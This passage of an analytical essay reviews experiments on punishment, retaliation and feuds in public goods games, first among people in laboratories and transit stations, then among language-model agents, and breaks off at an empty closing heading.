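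A third explanation is that many people behave decently whether or not anyone is likely to punish them. This would explain why selfishness did not rise in the single game, but not why contributions collapsed in the repeated one, unless these people stop contributing when others take advantage of them. The comparison with the repeated game favours the second explanation, though the first may also be true. In either case, a single round is a poor guide to what happens once offenders learn that enforcers are afraid.

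### Strangers in subway and railway stations

An enforcer in a laboratory experiment can lose at most her earnings from it. Someone who confronts a stranger in public may face insults or violence, so $L$ could be far larger. Field experiments can show how people behave under that risk, but experimenters cannot remove the risk to see how behavior would change.

Balafoutas and Nikiforakis had actors break two norms 150 times each in the main subway station in Athens. For the escalator norm, an actor stood on the left side, which passengers keep free for people walking up, and blocked the person behind for about eight seconds. The actor ignored the first request to move, and passengers counted as enforcers only if they insisted. For the littering norm, an actor dropped a piece of paper or a plastic bottle in front of a passenger in a corridor. Passengers enforced the escalator norm 29 times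 (19.3 per cent) and the littering norm 6 times (4 per cent).

In a separate survey of 150 passengers, 91 per cent said that littering would bother them quite a lot or a lot, and about 45 per cent said the same of blocking the escalator. Among those who would be bothered but would not confront the offender, 72 per cent gave fear of retaliation as a reason in the littering case and 45 per cent in the escalator case.

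Balafoutas and Nikiforakis suggest that people judge the risk of retaliation by what an offence reveals about the offender. Almost everybody knows that littering is wrong, so a litterer looks like someone who does not care about others and might become aggressive. A person standing on the wrong side of an escalator may not know the rule. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis point to a similar pattern in the laboratory game with open-ended retaliation, where the most extreme free riders were more likely to retaliate and less likely to be punished than milder ones. If this pattern is general, fear of retaliation protects the worst offenders most.

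People may also have enforced the escalator norm more often because violations delayed them. Of the 23 enforcers who gave a reason, 5 said they were just in a hurry. Excluding the same proportion of all escalator enforcement cases, along with one enforcer who gave another answer, still leaves an enforcement rate of about 14 per cent, well above the rate for littering.

People can punish an offender by confronting them or by refusing to help them. Refusing to help is harder to recognise as punishment, so it is less likely to provoke retaliation. *Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2014) found that strangers used both methods and confronted offenders less often when they could withhold help instead. It also found that other strangers did not reward those who confronted an offender. *How do we punish norm violators?* (2014),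 a press account of the study, adds that people were more likely to punish men than women by refusing to help.

In *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016) then varied how bad the offence was. At the two largest railway stations in Cologne, a woman threw either an empty coffee cup or a large bag of rubbish onto the platform near a passenger standing alone. In about half of the 404 trials, she dropped some books a few seconds later, so the passenger could help her or leave her to pick them up.

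After the woman littered, 19.8 per cent of passengers reprimanded her or told her to pick up the litter when no books fell, compared with 9.4 per cent when books did fall. About 12 per cent helped her with the books, compared with 43 per cent in the earlier study, in which the woman had not littered.

Passengers confronted her about as often over the cup (14.9 per cent of cases) as over the bag (14.4 per cent). Balafoutas and colleagues had calculated from laboratory results that the larger offence should more than double the rate. In a survey at the same stations, people found the bag more annoying but also feared retaliation more. Among those who would be bothered but would not confront the woman, 53.7 per cent gave this fear as a reason with the cup and 67 per cent with the bag. The worse offence may have raised both $v$ and $qL$ in the condition, leaving the balance about where it was.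 However, the difference in stated fear was only just significant (p = 0.049).

People were no less willing to help the woman after she threw down the bag than after she threw down the cup. Fear of retaliation cannot explain this, since nobody in the survey mentioned it as a reason for helping. Most respondents would treat both offenders the same way, either refusing help over even a small offence or helping regardless.

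People may withhold help because it is safer or because it is easier, since a passenger who refuses to help has only to stand still. *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* gives some independent support to the safety explanation. It reports that people's choice between direct and indirect punishment depends partly on the risk of retaliation, along with their emotions and what they could gain by changing the offender's behaviour.

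The field evidence that fear deters enforcers comes mainly from self-reports. The survey respondents were not the passengers the researchers had observed, and some may have cited fear because it seemed a more respectable excuse than indifference. Passengers' behaviour in Athens gave no sign that physical threat mattered. They confronted a man 1.90 metres tall in 10 of 100 cases, a man 1.70 metres tall in 12, and a woman 1.70 metres tall in 13. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis reply that even the shorter man may have been frightening enough to deter people. With 100 cases for each violator, moderate differences could also have gone undetected.

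Balafoutas and Nikiforakis doubt that fear of retaliation fully explains why passengers in an Athens station punished so much less than laboratory players, most of whom punish even when the target can retaliate. Laboratory players may be readier to punish, but the usual figures overstate the difference. The laboratory figure counts everyone who punished at least once in ten rounds, with three possible targets in each, while each passenger saw one offence and had one chance to respond. Per opportunity, Nikiforakis's players punished in 12.6 per cent of cases and the passengers in 11.7 per cent. This comparison understates how readily laboratory players punish offences, because many of their opportunities involved targets who had done nothing wrong.

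## How one retaliation becomes a feud

When Dan strikes back at Ann, she can let it go or retaliate. If she retaliates, he faces the same choice. The quarrel may end after one reply or do far more harm than the free riding that began it, depending on how strongly each of them responds to the other's sanctions.

### The response ratio

The response ratio, $r$, is the expected harm of the next retaliation divided by the harm of the sanction that provoked it. It depends on both how likely retaliation is and how much harm it would do. For example, $r$ is 0.5 if Dan retaliates half the time and takes as much as he lost, or if he always retaliates and takes half as much as he lost.

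If $r$ is the same at every step and below 1, a first sanction that takes $h$ points leads to a total expected harm of

$$H = h + rh + r^2h + \dots = \frac{h}{1-r}$$

For Ann's fine of 9 points, this gives:

| Response ratio | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Total expected harm, including the fine | Chance of a feud, if replies match the sanction in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 13.4 | 11% |
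| 0.55 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 20.0 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 90.0 | 81% |

The model is an illustration, not an estimate. The two lower ratios are the rates at which players in the taking game struck back at outsiders and at victims. Using them here assumes that each reply takes as much as the sanction before it and that later replies are as likely as the first. The game allowed only one reply, so its results can't be used to test either assumption. The ratio of 0.9 represents two very vengeful people.

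The totals also leave out the points that punishers spend. At the usual rate of 1 point spent for every 3 taken, a total of 90 becomes 120, ten times the 12 points the group lost to Dan's free riding.

Small changes in $r$ affect the total far more when $r$ is near 1 than when it is low. Raising $r$ from 0.33 to 0.38 adds about 1 point, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 90 points.

When $r$ is 1 or more, the expected harm no longer shrinks from step to step, and the total grows until somebody runs out of resources. Suppose each reply takes exactly 9 points. After Dan's first reply, Ann has 12 points and he has 32. Her reply leaves her with 9 and him with 23, and his next reply leaves her with nothing and him with 20. Ann can no longer punish. Dan wins this exchange because he started with the 20 points he had refused to contribute. If the players keep their identification numbers, Ann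 can start again next round with a new income.

### What raises the ratio

People who disagree about what a norm requires can each regard the other as the offender. Nikiforakis and colleagues use the term "normative conflict" for situations with several plausible rules about how one ought to behave. They created such a conflict in the public goods game by letting some players benefit more from the group account than others.

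An invented example shows how this can cause trouble. Suppose each point in the account pays Ann and Ben 0.5 points each, and Carla and Dan 0.3 each. The total is still 1.6, but three reasonable rules now demand different things:

| Rule | Ann and Ben each give | Carla and Dan each give | Ann and Ben each earn | Carla and Dan each earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody gives everything | 20 | 20 | 40 | 24 |
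| Everybody gives in proportion to the benefit | 20 | 12 | 32 | 27.2 |
| Everybody ends up with the same | 20 | 8.6 | 28.6 | 28.6 |

If Dan believes in equal earnings, he gives 9 points and thinks he has done his share. If Ann believes that everybody should give all 20 points, she sees that he is 11 short and fines him. Dan sees the fine as an unprovoked attack and retaliates, which Ann sees as a second offence. This misunderstanding is less likely with equal benefits, because all three rules are satisfied when everybody gives 20.

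In the experiment, punishment was much more likely to provoke retaliation and start a feud when benefits were unequal. The possibility of a feud sustained cooperation, but the losses from feuding cancelled the gains from cooperation.

Reuben and Riedl, in *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, surveyed people with no stake in the game and found that they too held definite but conflicting views of what was fair, based on efficiency, equality or equity. This suggests that the disagreement is not just an excuse that free riders invent. But unequal benefits could also cause feuds because players who benefit less resent the inequality itself and strike back harder, whatever they think the rule is. *Normative Disagreement and Public Good Provision in (Changing) Groups* points out that researchers rarely measure or manipulate the disagreement directly,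 so it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

Harm can also feel greater to the person who receives it than to the person who causes it. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill et al., 2003) showed this with touch. Two people took turns pressing on each other's finger through a machine. The experimenters told each to press as hard as the other just had, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose by roughly 40 per cent at each turn. The usual explanation is that the brain predicts the sensation from a person's own movements and dampens it, so an equal push feels too weak to the person who gives it.

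If people misjudged sanctions by the same amount and always replied, $r$ would be 1.4, and it would stay above 1 as long as they replied more than about 71 per cent of the time. But applying a result about fingertips to fines is an inference, and it does not suit the laboratory games well, because the player who takes 9 points and the player who loses them see the same number on the screen. The effect seems more plausible for insults or snubs, which nobody can measure exactly.

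Allies raise the ratio by adding replies. Suppose a sanction against Dan brings an equal reply from Dan himself with a probability of 0.4, and from each of two friends with a probability of 0.35. Then $r$ is 0.4 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 1.1, although each of the three would probably have let the matter drop. (For the quarrel to go on growing, Ann needs friends like his.)

Retaliation can also hit people who had no part in the quarrel. In Hugh-Jones and Leroch (2013), people played a prisoner's dilemma with partners from other groups and then decided how to allocate money. When they could punish, people whose partner had defected punished other members of the partner's group more than members of a third group. They showed no such bias when sharing out money, so the effect may be specific to punishment. Someone punished for a group-mate's offence then has a grievance of her own.

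### One mistake between two strict reciprocators

A feud can start even when nobody free rides. Suppose Ann and Ben both contribute everything, and both follow a strict rule: punish the other player if they punished you on the last move, and otherwise refrain. On the second move, Ann misreads Ben's contribution and fines him by mistake.

| Move | Ann, if both are strict | Ben, if both are strict | Ann, if she forgives once | Ben, if Ann forgives once |
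|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refrains | refrains | refrains | refrains |
| 2 | punishes by mistake | refrains | punishes by mistake | refrains |
| 3 | refrains | punishes | refrains | punishes |
| 4 | punishes | refrains | lets it pass | refrains |
| 5 | refrains | punishes | refrains | refrains |
| 6 | punishes | refrains | refrains | refrains |

In the strict case, the two agents take turns punishing each other indefinitely. Neither breaks the rule after the second move, and each can truthfully say when it retaliates that the other struck last.

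A further mistake can end the quarrel, as when Ann accidentally refrains from punishing on the fourth move. It can also make the quarrel worse. If she accidentally punishes on the fifth move, when Ben is punishing her, both will punish on every move from then on. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, each player punishes half the time in the long run, however rare the mistakes are. If unwarranted punishment is the only possible mistake, the pair eventually gets stuck in mutual punishment.

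Occasional forgiveness prevents this. If each player lets a sanction pass with probability $g$ and otherwise replies in kind, the response ratio is $1-g$. A mistaken fine of 9 points then causes an expected total harm of $9/g$ points. If the players forgive one sanction in three, the total is 27 points, with an average of two retaliations. If they forgive one in ten, it is 90 points, with an average of nine. Forgiveness works even if nobody knows who made the mistake. Ann could also end the quarrel by accepting Ben's reply as deserved, but only if she realises that she was wrong.

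The drawback is that forgiveness can leave offenders better off. Free riding gains Dan 12 points in a round. If Ann forgives him with probability $g$ and otherwise fines him 15, his expected loss is $15(1-g)$, which exceeds his gain only if $g$ is below 0.2. At $g = 0.2$, a mistaken fine of 15 would lead to an expected 75 points of harm between two players who respond this way to every harm. They could do better by forgiving retaliation more readily than free riding, provided they can tell the two apart.

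### Feuds in five stages of punishment

In *I Dare You to Punish Me* (2012), Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave players enough time and money to keep a feud going. Ninety-six biology students started with 20 euros each and played three rounds in groups of four, which changed every round. Each round began with players contributing either one euro or nothing. Five punishment stages followed, in which a player could spend up to one euro to punish each of the others, who lost three times the amount spent. Everybody saw who had punished whom.

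The researchers counted a feud whenever one player punished another, the target struck back, and the first player punished again, so every feud had at least two successive retaliations. They found 71 feuds in the 72 group rounds. The feuds lasted an average of 3.9 punishment stages, and 46 per cent stopped only because the round's five stages were over, so longer rounds would probably have produced longer feuds. The rest ended when one of the players did not retaliate against the last sanction.

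Feuds were less common when the first sanction was easy to justify. A feud followed in 23 per cent of the 106 cases where a contributor punished a non-contributor in the first stage, compared with about half of the cases where a non-contributor punished a contributor or the two had made the same choice.

These rates can be used to estimate the chance of a reply in the model. A feud requires two replies, so if both are equally likely, each has a probability of about 0.48 after a justified sanction and 0.71 after other sanctions. If every reply also took as much as the sanction before it, total harm would be about 1.9 times the first sanction when that sanction was justified and 3.4 times otherwise. This suggests that mistaken accusations are dangerous, because an accused player who has complied will see the sanction as unjustified. But this is an inference, because players in this experiment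 could see all the contributions, so those who punished contributors did not do so by mistake.

Justified sanctions were also so common that they started roughly four in ten of the first-stage feuds. Punishing only real offenders lowers an enforcer's risk of a feud but does not eliminate it.

Players who were never involved in a feud finished with an average of 17.05 euros, and those who were involved finished with 10.44. Both groups lost money on average. They had started with 20 euros and would have finished with 21.80 if everybody had always contributed and nobody had punished. Aggressive players may differ from others in other ways, so the gap does not measure the cost of feuding. Despite the losses, the share of players who contributed rose from 48 to 72 per cent over the three rounds. It is hard to say why without a comparison group that could not retaliate.

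Fehl and colleagues found far more feuds in groups than in pairs, but most of the difference reflects how many opportunities for a feud a group contains. They counted 0.99 feuds per group per round in the public goods game, compared with 0.11 per pair per round when 42 other students played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, and concluded that feuds are a feature of groups. A group of four contains six pairs, however, so the group rate is only about 0.16 per pair. The pairs also cooperated about 80 per cent of the time, which left them less to punish.

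### From punishing free riders to settling scores

Enforcement can quickly turn into retaliation. In the first of the five stages, contributors who punished non-contributors spent the most on punishment. In the later stages, spending no longer differed clearly by who had contributed, and players punished those who had just punished them, responding more harshly to heavier punishment.

*Cooperation Norms in Multiple-Stage Punishment* (Nicklisch and Wolff, 2011) reports an experiment designed to separate the two motives. At the University of Bonn, 144 students played ten rounds in groups of four. The groups changed every round so that nobody could carry a grudge over. In each punishment stage, players spent a point to announce whom they wanted to punish, then decided how heavily. New stages followed until nobody made an announcement. In half the sessions, bystanders also said whether they approved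 of each announced punishment.

In the first stage of the sessions without bystanders' opinions, the highest contributors took 32 per cent of their opportunities to punish the lowest, while the lowest contributors punished almost nobody. In the second stage, the highest contributors took only 6 per cent of their opportunities to punish the lowest, and the lowest contributors punished others at 5 per cent of theirs. Retaliation explains this change well, because low contributors mostly left high contributors alone until high contributors punished them.

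This helps explain "antisocial" punishment in one-stage games. When players can strike back within the round, most punishment of high contributors by low contributors is retaliation. In older experiments, some of it may also have been pre-emptive. Retaliation does not explain all of it, because in the sessions with opinions a few of the lowest contributors punished others in the first stage.

Norms persisted after retaliation began. Nicklisch and Wolff found that players' decisions fitted the same standard at every stage, that everybody should contribute everything, although contributions mattered less as a round went on. Bystanders judged sanctions by much the same criteria as the punishers. A later sanction may therefore mix revenge with a complaint about the original offence, which makes it easy for the punisher to believe she is still enforcing the norm.

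Most exchanges were short, with an average of 1.72 stages per round without bystanders' opinions and 1.92 with them. In those that continued, players kept announcing sanctions at about the same rate, at 4.1 per cent of their opportunities in the second stage, 5.3 per cent in the third, 4.3 per cent in the fourth and 5.1 per cent after that. This fits the model's assumption that a reply is about as likely late in a quarrel as early in it. But the rate may have held steady only because the most quarrelsome groups were the ones that reached the later stages.

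### Avoiding feuds by holding back or waiting

In other experiments, people hardly ever let a feud begin. Players in Nikiforakis and Engelmann's open-ended game, which ran for ten rounds, recognised the danger of feuds and chose strategies that avoided them. Fehl and colleagues counted only 0.03 feuds per group, and about 7 per cent of groups had enough punishment stages for a feud to be possible.

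The rules may explain much of the difference between 0.03 and 0.99. In the open-ended game, a player could spend a whole round's income on a single attack, so the first reply could be ruinous, and the round ended as soon as a stage passed without punishment. In the five-stage game, sanctions were capped, players had 20 euros to draw on, and the next stage came whether or not anybody had punished. Players could therefore afford to reply, and a player who did nothing in one stage could still take revenge in the next.

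Some players waited to retaliate until nobody could answer. The students did not know in advance how many punishment stages there would be, but after the first round they could guess. In each of the next two rounds, 10 of the 96 students spent heavily on punishment in the last stage. Part of that spending was a response to the stage just before, but 40 per cent of it in the second round and 47 per cent in the third avenged sanctions from the first three stages.

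In the open-ended game, where a feud could continue from one round into the next, players mostly avoided feuds by punishing less. Nikiforakis and Engelmann report that people punished free riders far less than when nobody could take revenge, and that cooperation and earnings fell further and further behind those in the game without revenge. The threat of feuds can therefore harm a group even when feuds are rare, because it deters people from punishing free riders.

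The effect of feuds on earnings is less certain. *Feuds in the Laboratory?* (Nikiforakis and Engelmann, 2008), an earlier version of the study, reports that total earnings when feuds were possible did not differ significantly from those in games without punishment or without the possibility of escalation. The published result is preferable, but the difference between the two versions suggests that the loss in earnings depends on which treatments one compares.

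### Whether groups gain in the long run

Ten rounds may be too few to judge, because punishment costs most at the beginning and the benefits come later. Engelmann and Nikiforakis therefore let 30 groups play for 30 rounds, ten groups in each of three conditions. One had no punishment, one had a single stage of anonymous punishment, and one had the open-ended game. These are the averages per player and round in each half:

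| | Contribution, rounds 1–15 | Contribution, rounds 16–30 | Punishment points, rounds 1–15 | Punishment points, rounds 16–30 | Earnings, rounds 1–15 | Earnings, rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.89 | 4.45 | – | – | 23.53 | 22.67 |
| One anonymous stage | 12.33 | 14.76 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 23.55 | 27.69 |
| Open-ended punishment | 12.74 | 12.53 | 1.05 | 0.80 | 23.45 | 24.34 |

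In the first half, earnings were almost the same in all three conditions. In the second half, groups with anonymous punishment earned more than the others because they contributed more and had less need to punish. Groups with open-ended punishment kept contributing but also kept punishing, and they earned 3.35 points less per player per round than groups with anonymous punishment. About 2 points of that gap came from the extra punishment and the rest from lower contributions.

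Open-ended punishment still more than doubled contributions, and it did not leave groups poorer than they would have been without any punishment. The gap in second-half earnings between open-ended and anonymous punishment was not statistically significant (p = 0.33), with ten groups in each condition and large differences among them, so the experiment does not prove that retaliation left groups worse off than anonymous punishment did. It is safer to conclude that anonymous punishment produced a clear gain over no punishment in the second half, while open-ended punishment did not.

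Long feuds broke out in only two of the ten groups, but those two accounted for most of the high punishment. In one of them, all four players were contributing 20 points by round 18. In round 19, one player contributed only 9, so he gained 6.6 points and the others lost 4.4 each. Another player then spent 27 of her 27.6 points on punishing him, which took 81 points from him, about twelve times his gain. In the next round everybody contributed 20 again, but he spent 10 points on punishing her in return. The two kept punishing each other until round 24, while the group went on cooperating fully.

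This group would have looked successful to anyone who checked only contributions. The case also shows that a feud can continue after a reply with a response ratio below 1. His first reply took 30 points, just over a third of what he had lost, yet the feud lasted another four rounds.

Cooperation collapsed in the experiments with a single stage for revenge, but it survived in several of the games with many stages. In Nicklisch and Wolff's experiment, for example, players still contributed half of their points in the last round, and earnings settled at around 24.5. One possible reason is that in a game with only one reply, nobody can punish the retaliator in return, so he risks only his fee. If others can answer him, he also has to consider the risk of further punishment, just as an enforcer does. The threat of a feud would deter retaliation as well as enforcement. The experiments also differ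 in their prices and in how they group players, so this explanation needs a direct test.

Bystanders may decide which effect is stronger, since they can punish the retaliator instead of siding with him. Kamei and Putterman found that opportunities for higher-order punishment raised both cooperation and efficiency, but only if players knew who had punished whom, in the past as well as the present, and anyone could punish anyone else. The numbers of punishment and contribution stages also had to be roughly balanced. Five chances to punish after every contribution, for example, would give players far more occasions to quarrel than to cooperate.

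## How language-model agents punish and react to punishment

A feud between AI agents can happen only if agents will give up resources to punish others and to retaliate when punished. Researchers have tested many times whether language models will punish, by giving a model the rules of an economic game as text and recording its choices. They have hardly tested retaliation. In most of the experiments, the punished agent cannot respond or does not know who punished it.

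### Whom agents punish

Many language models will give up points to punish an offender in a single encounter. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested eight models in two such encounters, 100 times each. In the first, two players start with 100 points, and each may give 50 to the other, who receives double that amount. The model learns that it gave and its partner did not. In the second, the model is an outsider who sees one participant gain 30 points by taking from another, who loses 50. In both cases, the model can give up 6 points to take 30 from the offender, or do nothing.

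Six of the models punished this often (the ones marked "reasoning" work through a problem in text before they answer):

| Model | Punished as the victim, out of 100 | Punished as an outsider, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 |

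Five of the six models punished more often as outsiders than as victims, and the sixth always punished in both roles. People punish more often as victims. But the models faced a partner who failed to give when they were victims, and saw somebody take when they were outsiders. The 30-point fine also fits taking better, because it cancels the taker's gain but leaves the ungenerous partner with most of the 100 points he received. The figures therefore don't show that models care more about other people's losses than their own.

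The OpenAI and Google reasoning models punished less than their non-reasoning counterparts, both as victims and as outsiders. Li and Shirado interpret this as a shift toward individual rationality, in which the model keeps its points and leaves enforcement to others. This interpretation fits DeepSeek and Claude less well, because their reasoning versions punished less as victims but more as outsiders.

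The character that a prompt assigns to a model also affects whether it punishes. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025), GPT-4o agents watched a player keep all of the 10 dollars he could have shared. Each agent could pay 2 dollars to take 6 from him. Every agent without an assigned character punished him. When each agent had a background and a personality, 64.8 per cent punished him if a future partner would hear about it, and 48.9 per cent did if nobody would (N = 400).

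When punishment was public, partners in a later exchange sent punishers 50 per cent of their money on average, compared with 41 per cent for agents that had not punished. The punishers also returned more of what they received, so the extra trust was justified. In the enforcer's condition from the section on deterrence, a good reputation raises $v$, the value of punishing. No agent could retaliate in this experiment, so it cannot show whether the gain in reputation would outweigh the risk of retaliation. The punishment rates also depend partly on the experiment's design. Cross and colleagues gave the agents personalities because unanimous punishment did not look human, and a deployed agent may have no such personality.

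In a repeated game with several players, an agent must also choose the right target to punish, and some models choose badly. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* reports on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model family. In each condition, 24 groups of four played ten rounds under the rules of Herrmann and colleagues, with the usual 1-to-3 punishment. The targeting slope in the table is the change in punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed. A positive slope means high contributors received more punishment.

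| Model size, in billions of parameters | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, first round | Change in last-round contribution with punishment | Correlation between punishment received and punishment dealt in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 | −0.25 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 1.41 | −2.20 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −2.32 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −1.97 | −0.13 |
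| 14 | 0.41 | 1.04 | −2.18 | 0.12 |
| 32 | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.51 | 0.04 |

Three of the six Qwen model sizes punished high contributors more than low contributors, and only the largest clearly did the opposite. Among people, much of this antisocial punishment is retaliation. The researcher argues that retaliation cannot explain it in Qwen, because the pattern appears in the first round, before any agent has been punished. This is true of the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, but the 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors more at first and reversed later, which the argument does not explain. The relationship between contribution and punishment also changed when the sanction was renamed a "fee" or "points", and the researcher treats it as a secondary finding that needs replication.

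Larger models sometimes punish players for contributing only slightly less than others, which creates many occasions for conflict. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 play the ten-round game together. In one game, a DeepSeek agent decided to punish a player who had given 10 tokens when the others gave between 12 and 15. It called the fee "a worthwhile investment" and cited a lesson from an earlier game.

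Agents that can either reward or punish others choose reward over punishment far more often than people do. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. Members of the first group could spend up to 20 extra tokens on these sanctions. Each token spent on a reward gave the target one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away. The researchers tested nine models or settings with five runs each, except for o1-preview and o3-mini at its highest reasoning level, which had one run each. In the human experiment they copied, people punished 1.66 times for every reward. The models punished between 0.00 times per reward (GPT-4o) and 0.88 times (o3-mini at its highest reasoning level).

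Agents with a low ratio may still have punished often, because some of them handed out rewards constantly. The payoffs give a rough estimate of how much they punished. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so without punishment the average agent would earn 40 tokens a round plus 0.6 for each token contributed. Any shortfall comes from punishment, which destroys four tokens for each one spent. GPT-4o agents contributed 13.71 tokens and earned 48.07, almost exactly the 48.2 expected without punishment. Llama-3.3-70B agents had a ratio of only 0.06 but fell 4.4 tokens short, which implies about 1.1 punishment tokens per agent per round. That is slightly more than people spent in the first half of Engelmann and Nikiforakis's experiment with anonymous punishment. GPT-4o-mini fell 7.5 tokens short. In its single run, o3-mini at the highest level fell 10.6 short and earned less than it would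 have if nobody had contributed or punished.

### Whether punishment raises cooperation

Adding a punishment stage makes people contribute much more. It has mostly failed to do so with language models, and Bin Tareaf found that it can even lower their contributions. Groups of four agents played ten rounds under the standard rules, with a punishment stage in some runs. Runs with and without punishment could be compared for nine of the twelve open-weight models tested. For four of those nine, last-round contributions were lower when agents could punish, by as much as 53 per cent of the endowment (more than 10 of 20 points).

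Agents bought punishment in a median of 97 per cent of runs and spent a median of 2.5 points per agent per round. At the 1-to-3 rate, that destroys 10 points per agent, including the points spent. Full cooperation earns each agent only 12 points more than no cooperation, so a group spending at this rate would be poorer than one that neither contributed nor punished, unless its members contributed nearly everything.

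Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Across eleven models, the rank correlation between spending on punishment and change in contributions was −0.84. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, never bought punishment, and their contributions did not change. Bin Tareaf concludes that groups of agents respond to punishment in the opposite way from people.

This conclusion goes further than the correlation supports, because the correlation is across whole models and doesn't show that any given agent contributed less after a fine. Agents could also have punished more because contributions were collapsing. In eight of the eleven models, agents without a punishment stage were already giving at least 78 per cent of their points in the last round, compared with about 15 per cent for people, so their contributions could fall much further than they could rise.

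The Qwen 2.5 results are harder to explain this way. Without punishment, those agents gave between 8.0 and 15.6 of their 20 tokens in the last round, so models of every size could have given more. None gave more with punishment, while people in the comparable experiment gave about 12 tokens more. Bad targeting does not explain this either, since contributions fell most in the 3-billion-parameter model, which punished high and low contributors about equally.

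A simpler explanation is that the prompts did not tell agents when they had been punished. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* prints the history that agents read before contributing, which lists everyone's contributions and the agent's own earnings but not punishments. At best, an agent could have noticed that it had earned less than it should have. Agents that could not tell they had been fined would have learned little from the fine, whereas people in the original experiment could tell.

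Letting agents communicate does not necessarily stop them from wasting tokens on punishment. When Madmoun and Lahlou let agents send a one-word message in the game with punishment, contributions rose from 48 to 71 per cent, but average earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Without punishment, agents contributing at these levels should earn about 258 and 285 tokens over ten rounds, implying that punishment cost each agent roughly 73 tokens without messages and 158 with them. The researchers say that agents that signalled goodwill were exploited and punished.

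With the multiplier raised from 1.6 to 4, agents with messages contributed everything and earned 480 tokens, slightly more than the 457.9 that agents earned without messages. Ten rounds of full contribution at that multiplier would pay 800 tokens, so either those games were shorter or agents kept punishing one another while everybody cooperated.

In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, agents with access to sanctions tended to contribute more, but they had chosen to join the group that allowed sanctions, so the difference may only reflect cooperative agents choosing that group. GPT-4o agents contributed two-thirds of their tokens with almost no punishment. There is some evidence that the prospect of sanctions matters, since an o1-mini agent in the group without them justified giving nothing partly by the lack of any mechanism to enforce cooperation. It could have joined the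 group with sanctions, but o1-mini agents did so only 28 per cent of the time.

Exclusion has worked better than fines. Cross and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 24 GPT-4o agents played six rounds in groups of four, with new partners each round. Agents could send notes about a group member to that agent's next partners, and in one condition they could also exclude someone from the coming round if two agents voted for it. Contributions rose over the rounds with exclusion, averaging 35.8 out of a possible 40 per group, and fell when agents had neither notes nor votes.

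Those votes were free, and because they were anonymous, enforcers had little retaliation to fear. The result is a good sign for that kind of sanction, but the researchers had first tried agents without an instruction to consider their long-term earnings. Without that instruction, exclusion added nothing to the effect of gossip. The researchers kept the version that matched the human data, so the match is weak evidence about how agents behave without such prompting.

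### Whether punished agents hit back

The only direct figures on retaliation are the correlations for Qwen 2.5, which lie between −0.13 and +0.12. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* interprets them as a sign that the agents do not retaliate.

The agents could not know whom to retaliate against. The prompt for punishing includes the line "They will not know who punished them." Anonymity alone might not have produced a correlation near zero, because Herrmann and colleagues' players did not know their punishers either, and those who had received more punishment still gave more punishment to the players who had probably punished them.

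The larger problem is that the agents may have had no information about being punished. The printed punishment prompt lists the current round's contributions and the prices, but no past sanctions. A language model has access to an earlier decision only if the experimenter includes it in the next prompt or provides some other form of memory. If the printed prompts are complete, even a model strongly disposed to retaliate would show a correlation near zero.

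Unreadable answers weaken the measure further. When the software could not find a number in an agent's reply, it recorded a punishment of zero. If these false zeros are scattered at random, they push a correlation towards zero, although the study argues that they hardly affect relative measures of this kind.

The other experiments rule out retaliation or do not measure it:

| Experiment | When the punished party can strike back | Whether it knows who punished it |
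|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado | Never, since the encounter ends with the sanction | Irrelevant |
| Cross and colleagues, punishment by an outsider | Never, since the punished player follows a script | Irrelevant |
| *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* | In the next round | No |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | In the next round | No, since the researchers reshuffled the identifiers every round |
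| Madmoun and Lahlou | In the next round | Yes, since the prompt lists every player's past punishments |

The last of these is the most useful, because an agent that read there that Player 2 had punished it could punish Player 2 in the next round. Madmoun and Lahlou were studying communication and training, and they mainly report contributions and earnings. One could still get a first estimate of retaliation from their game logs by comparing how often an agent punishes a player who has just punished it with how often it punishes a player who contributed the same amount but did not punish it. The prompts told agents that their sole objective was to maximise their own score, so the estimate would apply only to agents with that instruction.

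Agents sometimes mention the danger of retaliation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasons agents gave for their choices, and one category was avoiding retaliation or punishment. The category mixes fear of revenge with fear of an ordinary fine for contributing too little, and it covers what agents expected others to do rather than how they responded to being punished.

None of these experiments lets a punished agent retaliate against an identified third-party enforcer, and there may be no published experiment that does. The response ratio of language-model agents is therefore unknown. It could be close to zero, in which case a mistaken fine would provoke little or no retaliation, or high enough to sustain a feud.

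### The smallest experiment that would answer the question

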